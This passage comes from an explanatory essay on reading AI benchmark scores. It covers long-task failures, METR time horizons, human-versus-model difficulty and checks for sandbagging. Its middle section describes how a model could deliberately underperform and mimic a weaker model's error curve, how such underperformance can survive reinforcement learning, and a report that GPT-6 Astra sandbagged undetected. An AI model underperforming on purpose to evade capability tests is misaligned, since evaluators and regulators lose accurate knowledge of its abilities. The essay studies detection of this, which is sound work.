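In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. To get round any limit on output, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, each request starting where the last ended. The model still failed at around eight discs. Two copies working together did worse, struggling from four discs onwards and often moving the same discs back and forth.

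They concluded that output limits were not the only cause and that the model had a real weakness. They are probably right about the output limits, but splitting the solution into short requests doesn't reduce the number of moves the model has to get right. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would still solve eight discs only 8% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Gemini failed because individual moves were hard or because there were so many of them.

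Their River Crossing results separate length from difficulty much better. Once they used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which can take about 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Those solutions are far shorter, but so few sequences of moves work that one poor choice can ruin the attempt. Gemini also had little trouble with two-person boats, although the Apple team's models had failed to get three pairs across in one. That earlier failure therefore reflects a limit of those models, or of how the Apple team tested them, rather than a limit of language models in general.

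### Following a plan for thousands of steps

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required almost no reasoning. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The prompt contained the plan and all the knowledge the model needed, so any error had to come from carrying out the steps.

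Without written reasoning, nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every step right over 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the individual steps were already easy for the smaller ones.

Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. The researchers rewrote the earlier turns to test whether the cause was the longer text or the models' earlier mistakes. When every earlier answer was correct, most models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which the researchers attributed to the longer text. Accuracy fell further as they added more mistakes to the earlier turns. The largest models could handle the longer text, but earlier mistakes still made them less accurate. Models trained to reason before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer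 was wrong.

The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn while getting the final total right at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and other large models couldn't do more than six without writing out their reasoning. Reasoning models did far better:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

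Assuming any error makes the total wrong, GPT-5 gets about 99.99% of the steps right and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 99.8%. That small difference in accuracy lets GPT-5 do 18 times as many steps as Gemini. But this task is addition, and GPT-5 might be less accurate at keeping track of discs on pegs. A model can also add numbers in any order or in groups, but it can't do that with a sequence of moves that depend on one another.

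In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues went back to Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write long reasoning before answering. Each request gave the model the strategy, the last move and the current position, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The system discarded answers that were badly formatted or too long, and repeated each request until one answer had appeared three more times than any other.

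If an answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, a lead of *k* votes picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

With *p* at 99.9% and *k* at 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves. That makes the chance of finishing the puzzle about 99.9%, compared with practically zero without voting. These odds depend on the model not repeating the same mistake. To check this, the researchers ran it twice on 10,000 sampled moves, and no move was wrong both times. The full system then solved the 20-disc puzzle without an error.

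They also found that accuracy on a single move hardly changed as they added discs. This is strong evidence that a larger tower takes more moves but that each move is no harder. The models Apple tested probably got worse with more discs because they had to keep track of a long sequence, not because later moves required more insight. However, people supplied the strategy and divided up the task, so the whole system achieved the million-move result, not GPT-4.1 mini alone.

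### When people gain more from extra time

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. METR used it to compare human experts with AI agents, which are models that can run programs and act on the results. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent.

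The agents were ahead of people on short time budgets and behind on long ones, much like the invented model that beats people on easy questions and loses on hard ones. But the problems were the same at every time budget, so they can't have become harder. The agents produced and tested ideas quickly and then gained little from more time, while the people kept improving. This was a real weakness of the 2024 agents, but by METR's main measure, newer models can complete far longer tasks.

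### METR's time horizon

That measure is the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines as the time people typically take for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times experts on a range of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works, and the model may still fail many shorter tasks.

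Horizons have grown fast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on METR's software tasks at about five hours, and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in METR's original study.

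Test makers have struggled to keep up with AI models. In January 2026 METR (2026) raised its number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new set as nearly saturated. Opus 4.6 reliably failed so few tasks that the 95% interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guessed than measured.

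A 50% success rate may also be too low for practical use. If errors occur at a constant rate per hour of human work, the formula for *H* gives the horizon at other success rates. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. Someone who needs the model to be right nearly every time could reasonably be disappointed by it on tasks that take a person an hour.

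METR's time horizon doesn't show why a model fails. A week of human work might consist of thousands of routine changes or a few difficult ideas, and the measure doesn't distinguish between them.

### Work that needs judgment

METR addressed part of this problem in an update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Besides much longer tasks, the update included open-ended tasks that depend on judgment and can't be marked by a program. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

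Training may explain part of the difference. Developers improve models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy when a program can check them, as in coding and mathematics. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, because the result may take months to appear and people may disagree about it.

The shortfall is also getting smaller. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier it had rated every model clearly below the bar. It is hard to predict how quickly models will improve, because METR had only a few tasks of this kind and most of the human times in the new set were estimates.

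Length probably doesn't explain why models score philosophical arguments poorly, since judging an argument doesn't normally take thousands of steps. It doesn't seem to fully explain the companies' own results either. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original set. Faisal also cites an analysis by the author and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal figures from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Naam put the 80% horizon for real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Those ratios are rough, because the companies and METR may have measured human time or success differently. But if models fail real tasks much more often than test tasks of the same length, something other than length is making the real ones hard.

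### Changing length and difficulty separately

Very different models can get the same low score on long, hard questions. In the invented test, a 20% score in band five could come from 160 steps at 99% accuracy per step or from 10 steps at 85%. A tester can tell these cases apart by changing length and difficulty one at a time.

To measure the effect of length, the tester picks a kind of step that the model can do and strings more and more of them together. Sinha and colleagues' additions work well for this because every step is equally hard. If the model is right 99% of the time on one step, independent errors would produce these scores:

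| Steps | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 90% | 82% | 67% | 45% | 20% |

Scores close to these would suggest that occasional slips explain the decline. Lower scores would mean that the model gets less accurate as the task goes on. Higher scores would mean that the model fixes some of its mistakes or that its mistakes cluster in a few runs.

To measure the effect of difficulty, the tester keeps the number of steps the same and makes each one harder. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) includes a prompt for the first 30 moves of a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi, with the discs numbered in a scrambled order so that the model has to look up which disc is larger. A tester could compare scores on the same 30 moves with ordinary numbers and with scrambled ones. If the score were lower with scrambled numbers, the number of moves couldn't be the cause, because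 it is the same in both versions.

Real questions seldom allow such neat changes. The tester can instead give the model correct working up to some point in a band-five question and ask only for the next step. If the model gets 99% of these steps right, its low score on the full questions comes mainly from their length, and checking each step or dividing up the work should raise the score. If it gets only 85% right, it has trouble with the steps themselves, and the tester should look there for a capability limit.

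## Checking for deliberate underperformance

The checks so far assume that the model is trying to answer correctly, but it may be sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. In the invented test, a model able to solve 90 of the hardest 100 questions could deliberately get 70 of those 90 wrong and score 20, the same as a model at its limit. If it also lowered its band-four score to match and answered the easier questions normally, the two models would have the same score in every band.

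Researchers worry most about deliberate underperformance on tests for dangerous abilities, because a model that scores low may be released with fewer safeguards. The developer could also be responsible, by training a model to fail a regulator's test, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cut their emissions only during official tests.

Safeguards can lower a model's score in a way that looks like deliberate underperformance. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article, describes how the model's safeguards refused some benchmark questions or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. If evaluators count a refusal as a failure, the score falls because of company policy, not because the model chose to fail or reached its limit. Testers can find these cases by counting refusals and checking the logs for a change of model.

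### How psychologists detect faking

People sometimes fake memory loss or other impairments, for example to win compensation for an injury. Pearson, a test publisher, cites studies that found faking in 20% to 30% or more of examinations for injury and disability claims.

In one kind of symptom validity test, every question has two possible answers. For example, someone who claims to be red-green colour-blind might be shown a red square and a green square 100 times and asked each time to pick the green one. A person who couldn't tell them apart would get about 50 right. Guessing produces a score of 35 or lower only about 0.2% of the time, so someone who scores that low can almost certainly see the difference and is avoiding the right answer.

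According to Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, checking for below-chance scores catches only 40% to 60% of people faking poor performance in laboratory studies, although it correctly clears about 95% of genuine cases. Nearly half of fakers deliberately mix right and wrong answers to keep their total close to chance.

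The psychologist Richard Frederick's Validity Indicator Profile also looks at how scores change with difficulty. Frederick and Crosby (2000), in *Development and Validation of the Validity Indicator Profile*, describe a test with 100 nonverbal reasoning problems and 78 vocabulary questions, each with two options. Each point on the resulting performance curve is the person's average on ten questions of similar difficulty. According to Pearson's *Validity Indicator Profile*, the curve of someone answering honestly should start at 100%, fall as the questions get harder, and settle around 50% once the person is guessing.

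A person's curve can depart from this pattern even if they don't intend to fail. Some people try but make unexpected mistakes, and others answer without regard to the question. The test classifies people as deliberately choosing wrong answers if their curve stays at 30% or lower for a long stretch.

Frederick's *Validity Indicator Profile Interpretive Report* describes a sample case in which a man appears to have answered one part of the test honestly and faked the other. On the word questions, he got the ten easiest right and 63 of 78 overall. The last eight were designed so that the wrong answers would appeal to someone who was trying and the right answers to someone who wanted to fail. He missed all eight, which counted as evidence that he was trying.

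On the reasoning problems, he missed four of the ten easiest and scored 31 out of 100 overall. Someone guessing would score that low about once in 10,000 tests. He also scored far below chance across most of the middle difficulty range. Choosing wrong answers so consistently takes the same ability as choosing right ones, so the report uses his wrong answers to estimate how well he can reason.

Orthey and colleagues describe a study by Frederick and Foster in which fakers did worse than chance on easy questions and moved towards chance as the questions got harder. An honest test-taker's scores fall towards chance from above, so the two patterns are easy to tell apart. Other fakers are harder to catch. Pearson reports that the word questions detect 59% of invalid performances and correctly pass 94% of valid ones. According to Frederick's report, even a normal performance curve does not guarantee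 that someone tried their best.

### What the curve can show about a model

By these standards, the invented model probably wasn't trying to seem generally incapable or giving wrong answers at random throughout the test, because it scored 99 on the easiest questions. But a model that held back only on the hardest questions would produce the same curve.

People who fake an impairment have to guess which questions a truly impaired person could still answer, and they often guess badly. Faking may be easier for a capable model, since it only has to get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong to match the accuracy curve of a weaker model doing its best. It may also be able to predict which questions people consider hard, because it was trained on so much human writing.

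The question format determines whether a score of 20 out of 100 is suspiciously low. With two options per question, it would be overwhelming evidence that the model was avoiding the right answers. With four options, it would be little evidence of this, because a guesser would average 25 and score 20 or lower about 15% of the time. With ten options, 20 is above chance. If the model has to write its own answer, as on FrontierMath, chance is close to zero and no score can fall meaningfully below it.

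The curve is also useful only if the questions run from easy to hard for the test-taker, and the next section examines whether they do for models. Psychologists have found that their version can misjudge honest people who differ from those it was designed for. In Pearson's *Use of VIP test for persons with mental retardation*, the test classified the curves of only 8 of 40 people with an intellectual disability as normal effort, although it classified none of the 40 as deliberately choosing wrong answers. An honest model with unusual strengths and weaknesses could produce an erratic curve for a similar reason.

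### Trying the below-chance test on models

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether language models score below chance when told to do badly. The pilot study used three small models and 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. Each model answered every question under each of four kinds of instruction, for 24,000 trials in total. One kind told the model to underperform deliberately, as if it were a much weaker model.

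Before collecting any data, Cacioli decided to continue the research only if at least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the 10% that guessing would produce. None did, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

The instruction had little effect on two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini. Qwen's psychology score, for instance, only fell from 63.2% to 61.6%. The third model, Llama-3-8B, saw its psychology score fall from 57.6% to 41.8%, largely because it answered E or F 58% of the time, regardless of which answer was correct. On physics questions where the answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points. A model that favours certain letters scores closer to chance, but it would have to avoid correct answers to score below chance.

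Qwen and Phi scored well below chance when the instruction was more specific. Told to pick the answer least likely to be correct, Qwen scored 2.4% in economics and Phi scored 3.0%. So a score well below chance can still show that a model knows the answers, but the lack of one is poor evidence that the model is trying. Larger models might respond differently to the vague instruction, as might a model with its own reasons for failing.

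In a follow-up study, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, Cacioli gave two Llama models the same 2,000 questions. A vague instruction to do badly lowered one model's score from 38% to 30% and the other's from 41% to 33%. Both still did much worse on harder questions, as an honest model would. However, Cacioli counted a question as hard if the same model had missed it when answering honestly. The result therefore shows that the models kept missing many of the same questions, but not that they could judge difficulty and imitate an honest model's pattern of errors.

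### Looking for improbable answers

A closer equivalent of Frederick's curve comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. If *a* is 1, a model has a 95% chance on a question three units below its ability and a 5% chance on one three units above. Missing the first and solving the second would happen only about 0.2% of the time. A *person-fit* statistic combines such surprises across the whole test and flags patterns that are very unlikely at the model's estimated ability.

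Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tried this on HarmBench, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests. They told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible, either on every question or only on some. They set the threshold to flag 10% of ordinary models. The statistic then flagged at least 90% of the runs in which a model changed its behaviour on only some questions, but just 35% of the runs in which it did so on every question.

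A model that becomes more cautious on every question looks like one that is normally that cautious. Similarly, a model that held back evenly across a capability test could look like an honest but weaker model. The researchers caught 84% of the runs that the change had affected throughout by comparing each model with an earlier estimate of its own behaviour. A tester who has only one result for a new model can't make that comparison. The study also had only about 30 runs of each kind, and the models were following an instruction that made them look safer rather than less capable.

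Deliberate underperformance may be harder to detect when someone is trying to hide it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that auditors in an exercise could not reliably tell sandbagging models from honest ones.

### Can training bring out a hidden ability?

Testers can also try to remove sandbagging through training, without first detecting it. AI safety researchers disagree about how well this would work. According to the optimistic view, known as the "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis, if a model can do a task and people can check whether it has succeeded, they can nearly always get it to do the task with existing training methods. The hypothesis doesn't cover models that are vastly more intelligent than people.

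Suppose no person knows how to hack a certain computer, but a blue banana will appear on its screen if a hack succeeds. A model can hack it but deliberately doesn't. People can't show the model what to do, but they can easily see whether the banana has appeared.

The case for the hypothesis is that the model already has the knowledge, so training only has to get the model to use it. Whenever the banana appears, the trainers can reward the model, which makes it more likely to repeat the steps that led there. After enough rewarded attempts, the model should hack the computer reliably.

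Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes, may not reveal that a model is holding back, because it can only strengthen behaviour that the model produces. If a model that was holding back hacked a computer successfully once in a million attempts, 10,000 attempts would have only about a 1% chance of including a success to reward. The trainers would most likely see only failures, as they would with a model that didn't know how to hack the computer.

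Defenders of the hypothesis reply that holding back is risky for the model. If people know how to do the task, they can train the model on worked examples, and that training might also change the goals that made it hold back. A model that wasn't sure what people knew might therefore cooperate. But this argument relies on the model's uncertainty, so it fails when the model can be confident that nobody else knows the answer. If a model had invented a secret password, for example, people could test whether a password worked but couldn't teach the model to reveal it.

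Further training can recover abilities that a model is hiding, but some kinds of training can fail. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models built to deliberately underperform can continue to do so through reinforcement learning, but that training on worked examples quickly recovers the ability. Taylor and colleagues restored the full performance of their deliberately underperforming models by training them on a single correct demonstration. Both teams had built the underperformance into their models, and it might be harder to train out of a model that developed it without being made to.

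Sandbagging is easier to check for on most benchmarks because their makers have worked solutions as well as an answer key. Testers can train the model on a few of the solutions and retest it on the remaining questions, which directly applies the training definition of capability from the first section. If its score hardly changed, sandbagging would become a less likely explanation.

A jump in a model's score after this training wouldn't prove that it was holding back on purpose, since the same training sometimes improved the honest models that Taylor and colleagues tested. But the reason for the low score doesn't matter if the only question is whether the model has reached its limit. The method is harder to use on open problems such as the Erdős conjectures, where a computer can check a proof but nobody has a solution to train on.

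### How much weight to give this check

For an ordinary benchmark, deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is probably a much less likely cause of a low score than faulty questions or too little computing time. Developers want high scores on mathematics and coding tests and train their models to get them. A model also has no obvious reason to hide that it can solve a geometry problem. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that it had found no sandbagging while monitoring its internal use of Claude Opus 5. This is only modest reassurance, because OpenAI found that when researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on tests, it could do so without being detected.

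When sandbagging is rare, most flags will be false. Suppose that 1 in 100 low benchmark scores came from sandbagging, and that a check caught 90% of those cases but also flagged 10% of honest models. Among 1,000 low scores, it would flag 9 sandbagging models and 99 honest ones, so only 8% of flags would be correct. If a quarter of test-takers were faking, as in some injury claims, 75% of flags would be correct at the same error rates.

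It therefore makes sense to start with simple checks for refusals, unexpected failures on easy questions and scores below chance. Training the model on worked solutions is worth the extra effort when the model or its developer would benefit from a low score, as with a test used to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

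## Testing whether what is hard for people is hard for the model

The last premise of the inference is that questions that are harder for people are also harder for the model. Test makers usually sort questions by how many people solved them, or by their own sense of what people find hard. If different questions are hard for the model, its score in the top band is weak evidence of how much difficulty it can handle. To check the premise, we need to measure difficulty separately for people and for the model.

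### One scale for people and models

Item response theory, which the previous section used to look for improbable answers, puts ability and difficulty on the same scale. It gives the chance of a correct answer as *P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))), where *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a*, the question's *discrimination*, sets how steeply the chance rises with ability. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty. When ability is one unit higher than difficulty, the chance is 73% if *a* is 1 and 88% if *a* is 2. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, points out that two models with the same number of correct answers can get different ability estimates, because *a* varies between questions.

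Researchers estimate these values from a grid of right and wrong answers, with a row for each test-taker and a column for each question, so a question's estimated difficulty depends on whose answers are in the grid. Suppose that *a* is 1 and a model's ability is 2. The formula gives the model a 27% chance of answering a question correctly if people's answers put its difficulty at 3, but an 88% chance if other models' answers put it at 0. Someone who used the human figure would be too impressed by a correct answer. If people's answers put the difficulty at 0 and other models' answers put it at 3, they would expect the model to succeed 88% of the time, see it succeed 27% of the time, and might conclude that it had reached its limit on easy material.

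If people and models really shared one scale, the more able test-taker would have the better chance on every question. The invented test from the first section doesn't fit this, because the model leads in three bands and trails in two. We can put a number on the mismatch. When *a* is 1, the formula rearranges to

*θ* − *b* = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*))

If we calculate this for the model and for people and subtract, the difficulty cancels out and leaves the model's lead in ability:

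| Band | People | Model | Model's lead in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | +1.7 |
| 2 | 85% | 97% | +1.7 |
| 3 | 75% | 90% | +1.1 |
| 4 | 65% | 50% | −0.6 |
| 5 | 55% | 20% | −1.6 |

If people and the model shared one scale of difficulty, the last column would show the same number in every row. Averaging could explain part of the change, since the score of a group of strong and weak people falls more slowly than any one member's. But to explain all of it, people's abilities would need a standard deviation of about three units, which would give someone one standard deviation above average 20 times the average person's odds of answering each question correctly. More likely, something in bands four and five is harder for the model than for people.

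### Questions that are harder for one group

Psychologists say that a question shows *differential item functioning* if test-takers from two groups have different chances of solving it even when their overall ability is the same. For example, a mathematics problem in complicated English is harder for someone still learning the language than for a native speaker who is equally good at mathematics.

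In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues treated chatbots as one of the groups. They used a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken and a 40-question mathematics section from a university entrance exam. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of three companies, took each test 20 times. For each question, the researchers used a test-taker's score on the other questions to predict whether they would answer correctly, then checked whether the prediction improved when it also took into account whether the test-taker was a student or a chatbot.

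It did so substantially for 10 of the chemistry questions and 10 of the exam questions. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with random groups of students in place of the chatbots. This produced no false alarms on the exam, but it showed that at least one of the flagged chemistry questions was unreliable. Some of the other differences were very large:

| Chemistry question | Students | Chatbots |
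|---|---|---|
| 6: diagrams of particles in a solution | 92% | 48% |
| 15: gas volumes, with a hint in the wording | 78% | 37% |
| 16: concentration over several steps | 43% | 92% |
| 17: conservation of mass | 48% | 98% |
| 19: which substance gains electrons | 37% | 80% |

The published success rates also let us rank all 22 questions by difficulty, once for the students and once for the chatbots. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is about 0.04, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The students scored 88% on the 11 questions they found easiest and 55% on the other 11, while the chatbots scored 75% and 78% on the same two sets. Knowing which questions on this test are hard for people is therefore almost no help in predicting which ones the chatbots will fail.

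Two chemistry experts thought the chatbots had trouble with diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations, and did well when a question called for applying a rule or avoiding a common student misconception. These explanations are tentative, because the experts knew which group each question favoured before they explained why, and they didn't compare these questions with the unflagged ones. The chatbots also had to answer a whole test from one PDF file and return a list of final answers, which may have caused some of their failures.

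The method can only find questions that stand out from the rest of a test. If every question included a diagram that the chatbots couldn't read, their estimated overall ability would be lower, and no single question would look unusual.

### How well the rankings agree

Larger studies have found more agreement than this chemistry test shows, but usually not much. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models the questions from four exams and estimated each question's difficulty from the models' answers. They compared these estimates with how difficult the questions were for students, which the exam makers had measured in trials.

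| Exam | Correlation | Hardest third for students: solved by over 90% of models | Easiest third for students: failed by most models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70% | 0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 26% | 0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32% | 1.3% |

With a correlation of 0.39, the question that students find harder in a random pair is also harder for models roughly 63% of the time. With a correlation of 0.13, this drops to about 54%, barely better than chance.

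The last column, which matters for interpreting a below-human score, shows that hardly any questions were easy for students and hard for most models. On these exams, the mismatch came mainly from questions that were hard for students but easy for models. The low medical correlation is also partly a ceiling effect. Over 90% of the models solved 76% of the medical questions, which leaves few differences in difficulty to rank.

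Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, had far more models but weaker human data. They took published results on six sets of questions, each answered by between 4,354 and 5,870 models, and estimated difficulty with the simpler version of the formula, in which *a* is 1 for every question. As proxies for human difficulty, they used measures such as school grade, expert ratings, answer length and number of reasoning steps.

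Most of these stand-ins had little or no relation to difficulty for the models. The strongest correlations were 0.56 for answer length in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. But neither measure was consistent across tests. The number of steps had a correlation of −0.08 with difficulty in MATH, and longer answers went with easier questions (−0.28) in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. These results are a good reason not to rely on labels such as "grade 8" or "expert level" when judging a model. They are weaker evidence about what people actually find hard, because a long answer isn't necessarily hard for people.

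Difficulty ratings by people who know the subject may be a better guide to what is hard for models. *RIDE* (2025) compared models' accuracy on mathematics problems with difficulty ratings from the Art of Problem Solving, a mathematics education company, and found a correlation of −0.52, so models tended to be less accurate on problems rated harder. The match between people and models also varies by subject. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found the closest match on one set of reading questions, where the correlation between a model's probability of answering correctly and people's success rate ranged from 0.32 to 0.56, depending on the model. On some other questions, the models were more confident in the correct answer when the question was harder for people.

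Translating a question can also change how hard it is for models. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested 102 fairly small models on the same 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages. The correlation between the problems' difficulty in two languages averaged 0.50, with 0.72 for German and Russian and 0.19 for French and Telugu. If difficulty depended only on the mathematics, the problems would rank nearly the same in every language. So a correlation of 0.4 or 0.5 between people and models doesn't by itself show that they do mathematics in different ways, since the correlation between models tested in two languages may be no higher.

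### Errors on the same questions

Difficulty rankings compare groups, but researchers can also compare two individual test-takers by checking whether both get the same questions wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) did this with image-recognition networks and people.

Two accurate test-takers will often agree by chance, so the measure has to allow for that. If their accuracies are *p* and *q* and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on this share of questions:

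*c* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If they actually agree on a share *o*, their *error consistency* is

*κ* = (*o* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Two people who are each right 75% of the time would agree on 62.5% of questions by chance. If they agreed on 80%, *κ* would be 0.175 / 0.375, or 0.47. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance.

When people and networks had to recognise objects from line drawings, error consistency (*κ*) averaged 0.32 between two people and 0.55 between two networks, but was close to zero between a person and a network. Consistency between people and networks was also close to zero on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs didn't make more human-like errors. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks probably used very different strategies. High consistency wouldn't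 have proved that the strategies were the same, because different methods can fail on the same pictures.

These networks are now old and did a different job from language models, but later results on language models show a similar, weaker pattern. In Greg Burnham's pooled FrontierMath runs, different models mostly solved the same problems. Li and colleagues asked models to predict how hard each exam question would be for students. The models' predictions agreed more with one another than with the students' results, with which their average correlation was only 0.28. GPT-5 (0.34) did worse than the older GPT-4.1 (0.44). These poor predictions make it a little less likely that a model could sandbag convincingly by failing exactly the questions that people find hard.

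### What human difficulty can predict

Human difficulty still helps predict where models fail on some sets of tasks. METR's time horizon relies on models succeeding less often at tasks that take people longer. Human difficulty also predicts a lot about the invented model. Its 144 misses are split 1, 3, 10, 50 and 80 across the five bands. If human difficulty were irrelevant, each band would have about 29.

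So a score that falls across bands sorted by human results is evidence that difficulty for people and difficulty for the model are related, but it doesn't show that they rise at the same rate. By the rearranged formula, the questions get under 3 units harder for people from the first band to the last, but about 6 units harder for the model. The model's extra difficulty might come from the skill the test is meant to measure, or from length, diagrams or something else that tends to come with harder questions.

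Models also resemble one another closely enough that a few measurements can distinguish them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed more than 5,000 safety questions answered by 192 models, and found that 1% to 3% of the questions were enough to predict the models' results on the full set. Kordi and colleagues found that difficulty estimates from their thousands of models held for a family of newer models they had left out, whose accuracy fell steadily from the easiest questions to the hardest. A tester can therefore use other models' results to build a difficulty scale for a new one. But models may differ from people in ways that they don't differ from one another.

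### Rating what a question demands

Another approach is to rate what each question requires before looking at anyone's results. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe, a method that does this with 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it would take a person. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or above, with a description and examples for each level. GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

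A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. To keep other difficulties from interfering, the researchers count a question towards a scale only if none of its other demands is rated higher than its demand on that scale. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge, and it correctly answers 62% of the questions used to measure this. Adding hundreds of copies of each level 5 question would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Unlike an estimate from item response theory, its ability also doesn't change when other models are added to the comparison.

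The ratings can suggest why a model fails. Suppose its abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on undemanding reasoning tests and below 15% on demanding ones. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), this explains why some studies find that AI can reason and others find that it can't.

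To test the method, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of 15 models to predict from the ratings which questions the model would get right. Given one question that the model solved and one that it missed, the program gives the solved one a higher chance of being answered correctly 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This falls to 81% for types of task that were not in the program's training data and 75% for new benchmarks. So the ratings capture much of what makes questions hard for these models, though far from all of it.

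ADeLe doesn't measure how people compare with models, because its levels come from written descriptions, not from human results. A level 4 question in one ability may be much harder for people than a level 4 question in another, and Romero and colleagues found such differences. The ability estimates are also least certain for the best models, because they still succeeded fairly often at level 5, where there were few questions.

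### Putting people on a capability index

Epoch AI combines models' scores on many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It works much like item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of questions. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. To add people to the scale, researchers treated groups such as average adults, skilled generalists and committees of experts as extra test-takers.

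They soon ran into the problem of crossing scores. Most people do nearly perfectly on abstract visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single number can put people above models on one test and below them on another. The researchers first left out eight benchmarks that people find easy, which made the index workable but removed the tests on which people did best. They then replaced the single ability with four, each of which counts for more on some benchmarks than on others:

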